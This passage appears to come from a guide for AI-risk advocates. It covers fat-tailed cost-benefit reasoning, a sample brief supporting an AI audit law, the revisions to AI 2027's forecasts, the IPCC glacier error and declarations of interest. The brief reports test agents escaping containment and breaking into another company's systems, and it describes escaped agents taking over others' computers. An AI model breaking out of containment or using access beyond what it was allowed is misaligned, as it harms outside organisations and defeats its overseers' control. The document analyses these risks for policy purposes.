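Two economists argued about the same difficulty with climate change. Martin Weitzman set out his side in the 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and with limited data they can't rule out very high values. The probability of extreme warming therefore shrinks only slowly as the warming gets worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

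Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. The $1 trillion loss then adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, and so does each larger one, so the total depends entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. If each tenfold larger loss is only a hundredth as likely, the first three losses add $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million, and the total never gets much above $1.1 billion, however many larger losses the analyst includes.

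Losses in dollars are limited, because people can't lose more than everything they have, but Weitzman measured losses in welfare. Economists commonly assume that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, and that the hurt grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of such a danger depends mostly on how it treats the worst cases, and that economists should stop presenting the results as precise. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on the climate.

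William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people's dread of zero consumption has to be unlimited. If it were, they would give up nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of it, and no society behaves like that. He also argued, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that a climate catastrophe would require unexpectedly fast warming, severe damage, and governments that failed to respond as they learned more. Weitzman answered that carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that governments may learn too late.

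Nordhaus seems right that the infinite expected loss comes from an assumption about preferences that few people share. But even without that assumption, the answer seems to depend on the worst case, as Weitzman argued. For AI, the most important dispute is over whether people will learn of a danger in time to act. People can treat the worst case much as Nordhaus did if they think companies and governments will notice a dangerous system in time, but not if they expect a failure that nobody can reverse.

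### Keeping the argument within bounds

One practical answer is to cap what people would pay. Jones's $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent risk exceeds a year's average income. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows whether it holds for a risk a hundred times larger. Shulman and Thornley suggest a cap for measures that mainly benefit future generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They argue that governments should spend on these only what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

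A government can also ignore probabilities below a certain level. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks that officials think less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). A floor like this rules out arguments like Pascal's wager. But officials have to estimate a probability before they can apply the floor, and Mengesha and colleagues object that it excludes the novel dangers AI is likely to bring. Officials can also easily misapply it by accident, since ten versions of one disaster can each fall below the floor while their combined probability is well above it.

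Comparing a measure with other uses of the money is a better test. A measure that just breaks even saves lives at about $10 million each, so a road-safety scheme that saved them for $2 million each would be a better buy. Advocates can also make comparisons within AI policy. The basic version of CAISI would cost $11 million a year more than IFP's figure for its current budget, and that increase is less than the audits would cost. Companies would pay for nearly all of the audits, so Congress couldn't simply move the money to CAISI, but the same few experts would do the work in either case. An advocate of audits should be able to say why those experts would do more good as auditors than at CAISI.

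The measure also creates risks. Auditors would see a developer's security arrangements and could leak them. A clean report might make the developer's staff or customers less careful. If audits cut the yearly risk by 1 in 30,000 but add 1 in 100,000, the net reduction is about 1 in 43,000, which still passes the $1 trillion test. If they add 1 in 50,000, the net reduction is 1 in 75,000, which fails. When the case for a measure depends on a reduction of 1 in 180 million, nobody can tell whether the measure makes things better or worse. This worry is greatest for strong measures such as a ban, which might push development towards less careful companies or countries.

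The last answer, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is to prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if the extreme risk is negligible. Ideally, these measures would also help if the risk is high. To find government capabilities that meet this standard, Mengesha and colleagues rated capabilities against a range of AI crises, without giving any crisis a probability, and then applied several decision rules. Under one rule, a capability qualifies if it helps in many crises and doesn't backfire. Under another, it qualifies only if nothing can replace it in the worst cases.

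Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. If that holds up, a government could start work on these before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is. The evidence is thin so far, because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they call the ranking tentative. The order also changed under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do that in only 4 per cent of the crises, while containing a deployed AI system did best, at 32 per cent.

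An advocate can simplify this check by removing the most extreme loss and seeing whether the proposal is still worth its cost. If no disaster exceeded $100 million, the audits would have to prevent one $100 million incident about every five years to be worth their cost. They might, given the break-ins of 2026, but promising that would overstate the case. The case is much stronger if losses can reach $100 billion, even without counting extinction. A permanent ban on superintelligence would fail the same check.

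### A brief for the audit law

The brief below uses a loss of $100 billion, the low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions". A larger figure would make the threshold look easier to meet, but it would also be easier for opponents to dispute.

> We ask the committee to keep the yearly independent audits that SB 315 requires from January 2028, and to make sure they cover the security of test environments. AI agents that escape a developer's control could take over other organisations' computers. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic warned that this could happen within six to twelve months and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. We know of no reliable estimate of how likely it is. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and its containment failed. The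 incident doesn't show how often this would happen with safeguards on, or that a much larger attack would succeed. The audits would cost about $18 million a year more than developers and the state would otherwise spend, assuming ten developers and 5,000 hours of auditors' time for each. Much shorter audits would cost about $4 million, and much longer ones about $71 million. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the $18 million audits are worth their price if they lower its yearly chance by at least 1 in 5,400. If that chance is 1 in 100 today, they would have to prevent about one such disaster in 54. We think they would, because an outsider can find poor containment before a test begins, but nobody has measured this. If the chance is already below 1 in 5,400, the audits are not worth their price on this ground. Our case does not depend on any estimate of the chance of human extinction. Our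 main doubt is whether auditors will find serious faults that developers miss. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under this law, and a clean report could create false confidence. The first audits will also come too late for the period covered by the September warning.

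## Correcting estimates and declaring interests

Parts of the brief for the audit law will soon be out of date. By September 2027 people will know whether escaped AI agents did the damage that Amodei warned of, and the first audits in 2028 will show how many hours an audit takes. An organisation that expects to revise its figures should keep a record of what it believed when it published them, and why. For the audit costs, the record could look like this:

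| Entry | Cost of the Illinois audits |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2026 |
| Definition | What developers and the state would spend each year beyond what they would spend without the law |
| Estimate | $18 million; about $4 million with very short audits and $71 million with very long ones |
| Evidence | EU rates for outside assessors; the hours are an assumption |
| What would change it | A professional standard that sets the length of an audit, or a federal law that requires the same audits |
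| Next review | Early 2029, after the first year of audits |

If the organisation has said in advance what would change its estimate, opponents will find it harder to portray an honest revision as a retreat.

A vague definition can make a forecast impossible to check. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but asks for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The post had to define the term more precisely before it could estimate the forecast's probability at about 6 per cent.

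### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

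The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, were later. The two can differ widely, because a forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

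AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives median forecasts from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
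| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Corrections to the group's forecasting model caused part of Lifland's first delay. After the blogger titotal criticised the model, its authors apologised and agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent the model well.

Then, in April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier again.

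### How the authors graded themselves

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. The first month of 2027 is 21 months after they published the scenario, and at 65 per cent of the pace those months would take

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

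which puts the start of the story's most dramatic year at about the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it in mid-2028.

The individual results varied. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, and this gain was about a fifth of the one they predicted. But OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on an erroneous graph they had shared. They reported both figures.

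The overall grade also depends on how one averages. Counting each of the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power, the authors averaged by category instead and led with that less flattering number.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades don't measure quite the same thing. They also admitted new misses. China had not centralised its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not risen.

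As a reader commented on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, claims about whether a model is really aligned can't be checked until something goes wrong, unlike predictions about revenue and test scores. Accurate revenue predictions are therefore only weak support for the AI 2027 ending in which everyone dies.

The August update also corrected the authors' failure to make clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had made a different assumption from the one the supplementary material implied. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to refute, because any deliberate slowdown would excuse a missed date.

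### What the revisions cost them

The move to later dates made the news in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc. said that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. Nobody at the AI Futures Project had confidently predicted AGI or extinction in 2027.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, but press reports often described a move of seven years, from 2027 to 2034. The reports compared a mode, 2027, with a different kind of figure. The 2034 date was also for superintelligence, not AGI, and came from a website that used Lifland's assumptions by default. Kokotajlo and his coauthors acknowledged that they had not displayed their old medians prominently, and they changed the website's default. AI 2027 could have avoided much of the trouble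 by leaving the year out of its title.

On 12 October 2026, after the forecasters had twice moved their dates earlier, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Taylor Voss, 2026) still made the mistake of presenting the January figure as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, alongside arguments that current methods won't reach AGI. This gave readers who wanted to dismiss the warning a reason to do so, and they were unlikely to see a correction on the forecasters' own blog.

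Nobody seems to have measured trust in the authors before and after the revisions, so we don't know whether the revisions raised or lowered their credibility overall. Readers thanked them in the comments, but people who comment on a forecasting blog already like forecasters who update. The headlines show that the revisions did some harm, but not how much or whether any legislator changed their mind.

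The direction of the changes counts in the authors' favour. A forecaster who expects to choose a later date next year should choose it now, so honest revisions should not all go the same way, and a group that only ever postponed its predicted disaster would deserve more suspicion. Kokotajlo's revisions have gone both ways. The median implied by his forecasts moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, a far bigger change than the postponement that made the news.

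### The glaciers of 2035

A factual mistake needs a different kind of correction from a forecast that new evidence has changed. In 2007 the IPCC's working group on the effects of climate change wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if current trends continued. But in the next sentence it wrote that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

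MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that the glaciologist Graham Cogley later looked for the source and found two: a New Scientist news story about an unpublished study, and an article which estimated that the glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350. 100,000 is a fifth of 500,000, so somebody probably copied the figure from the article and rearranged the digits of the year. The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF rather than either of these sources.

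Reviewers had noticed problems before publication. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the United Nations and the IPCC requested after the scandal, reproduces their comments. One reviewer wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The chapter's writers noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited research on glaciers in the western Himalaya that seemed to be growing, and the writers noted that they couldn't get hold of the research. The Indian government asked for the claim to be supported with a reference or deleted in the summary for policymakers. That summary was published without the claim, but the chapter and the technical summary kept it.

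The IPCC then handled the discovery badly. When an Indian government report questioned the alarm about the glaciers, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science", according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*. On 19 January 2010 he was still speaking hypothetically, telling reporters, "Let's say we slipped up on one number" (AFP, 2010). The next day the IPCC (2010) conceded that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret. The statement did not mention the number 2035, give a better estimate or promise an erratum. It came more than a month after the error became widely known.

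A better correction could have been shorter:

> Our 2007 report says that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. We have no sound evidence for that date and withdraw it. Two reviewers raised problems with the passage and we failed to follow them up. Our conclusion that mountain glaciers will keep losing ice this century is based on other research and has not changed.

Polls in Britain and the United States showed less public confidence in climate science afterwards. But hackers had released climate scientists' private emails at about the same time, so the polls can't show how much of the fall was due to the mistake about the glaciers. *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) points out that the criticism did not come only from people who doubted climate change.

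The InterAcademy Council advised the IPCC to set up an executive committee that could approve corrections between the panel's yearly meetings. It also recommended rules on conflicts of interest and more authority for the editors who oversee reviewers' comments. It found that IPCC authors had attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that they were hard to refute, and asked them to say whether a probability came from measurements, models or expert judgement. In 2011 the IPCC created an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for handling suspected errors.

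A small advocacy group can copy the useful part of this cheaply. Before publication, someone who did not write the briefing should open every source and check that it contains the number cited. After publication, one named person should have the authority to correct the briefing without waiting for a board meeting, and should send the correction to every office that received the original.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

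Accurate and promptly corrected figures won't satisfy people who think the speaker has a commercial motive. After the resignation and Amodei's essay in September 2026, critics argued that AI companies profit from warnings about their own products. One version of the argument is that the warnings are advertising, because software powerful enough to kill everyone must also be capable enough to run an office. Another is that they distract from harms such as plagiarism. A third is that the companies seek regulatory capture, through rules that only a few large firms can satisfy.

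GZERO Media links the warnings to finance. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending borrowed money on data centres. Excitement about powerful models would help the share sales, and an agreed slowdown would suit companies that were struggling to finance and build the data centres.

Scott Alexander replied in October in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, calling all these stories "clearly false" for three reasons. The first is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also cites people such as Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the best-known of the unworried experts, runs an AI company worth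 $3 billion.

His second reason is that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he was debating the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

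The third is that such a plot would be stupid. Big Technology similarly argues that the warnings are "a massive failure" as marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres just when the companies have to grow fast to justify their valuations.

Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell software. It is less clear-cut than he suggests, because Geoffrey Hinton, whom he describes as unaffiliated, worked at Google until 2023. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, so he has a reputation to defend, and readers should know that when they weigh his argument.

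His reply doesn't answer the harder part of the charge, because sincere people can still be influenced by their interests. Amodei may have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still choose the remedy, timing or wording that suits Anthropic. In his 2015 post, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and most founders presumably think they are the good guys. Later that year he said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies".

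Audit requirements could also plausibly lead to regulatory capture, by burdening small developers more than large ones. An audit that costs the smallest covered developer 0.7 per cent of its revenue would, at the same price, cost a developer earning $50 billion only 0.007 per cent. A large company can sincerely support audits and also benefit from the burden on a smaller rival. Illinois exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

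When outside experts agree, it shows that someone can believe in the danger without being paid to, but not that the estimates are right. The people who dismiss the danger, including LeCun, may be sincere too.

### What to declare

A speaker's motive matters more when the audience can't check the claim, though it can't make the claim false. Anyone can recalculate the audit estimate, whoever wrote it, but listeners can't recalculate a p(doom) or examine test results that a company shows only in private, so they have to rely partly on what they know about the speaker.

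The InterAcademy Council distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A conflict requires an interest, usually financial, that the outcome could directly affect. Someone who has argued for a ban on superintelligence for twenty years is biased but may have no conflict. The council's list of relevant interests includes jobs, consulting, shares, patents, speaking fees and research grants. An AI safety organisation could adapt it and publish:

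- its largest funders, what share of the budget each provides, and whether they own part of an AI company
- staff who recently worked for an AI company or a regulator, or are about to
- shares and options in AI companies, including those that people kept after leaving
- any contract, grant or job that the organisation could gain if its proposal became law

Advocates should tell legislators about their financial interests before an opponent does, even when the effect of those interests is unclear. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. It isn't obvious which way his stake in Anthropic would bias him, since a pause might hurt the company or hold back its rivals.

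The last item applies to groups that want mandatory audits and hope to carry them out. It also applies, more loosely, to people who resign in protest. Big Technology points out that speaking out against AI companies can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. A fair account of Coxon's interests includes both these possible rewards and the large sum in shares he probably gave up.

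For an invented organisation, the declaration could read:

> One donor, who owns shares in Anthropic, provided 40 per cent of our budget this year. Two of our 15 staff used to work for OpenAI, and one of them still holds shares worth more than $100,000. She did not work on this briefing. We do not carry out audits and would receive no money under the bill.

The same questions apply to people who say that regulation costs too much. The think tank behind the disputed €31 billion figure for the EU AI Act lists large technology companies among its supporters, and DIGITALEUROPE, which supplied the €3.3 billion estimate, represents the industry. The European Commission, which published a much lower figure, also had an interest, because it was trying to get its own law passed. These interests are reasons to check the calculations, but they are not what makes the €31 billion figure wrong.

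A committee can ask every witness for the same declaration of interests, whether the witness wants a ban, an audit or no law. An investor who testifies that audits would ruin American AI should state which developers he has invested in. A company that supports a bill should state the bill's cost to itself and to a smaller competitor.
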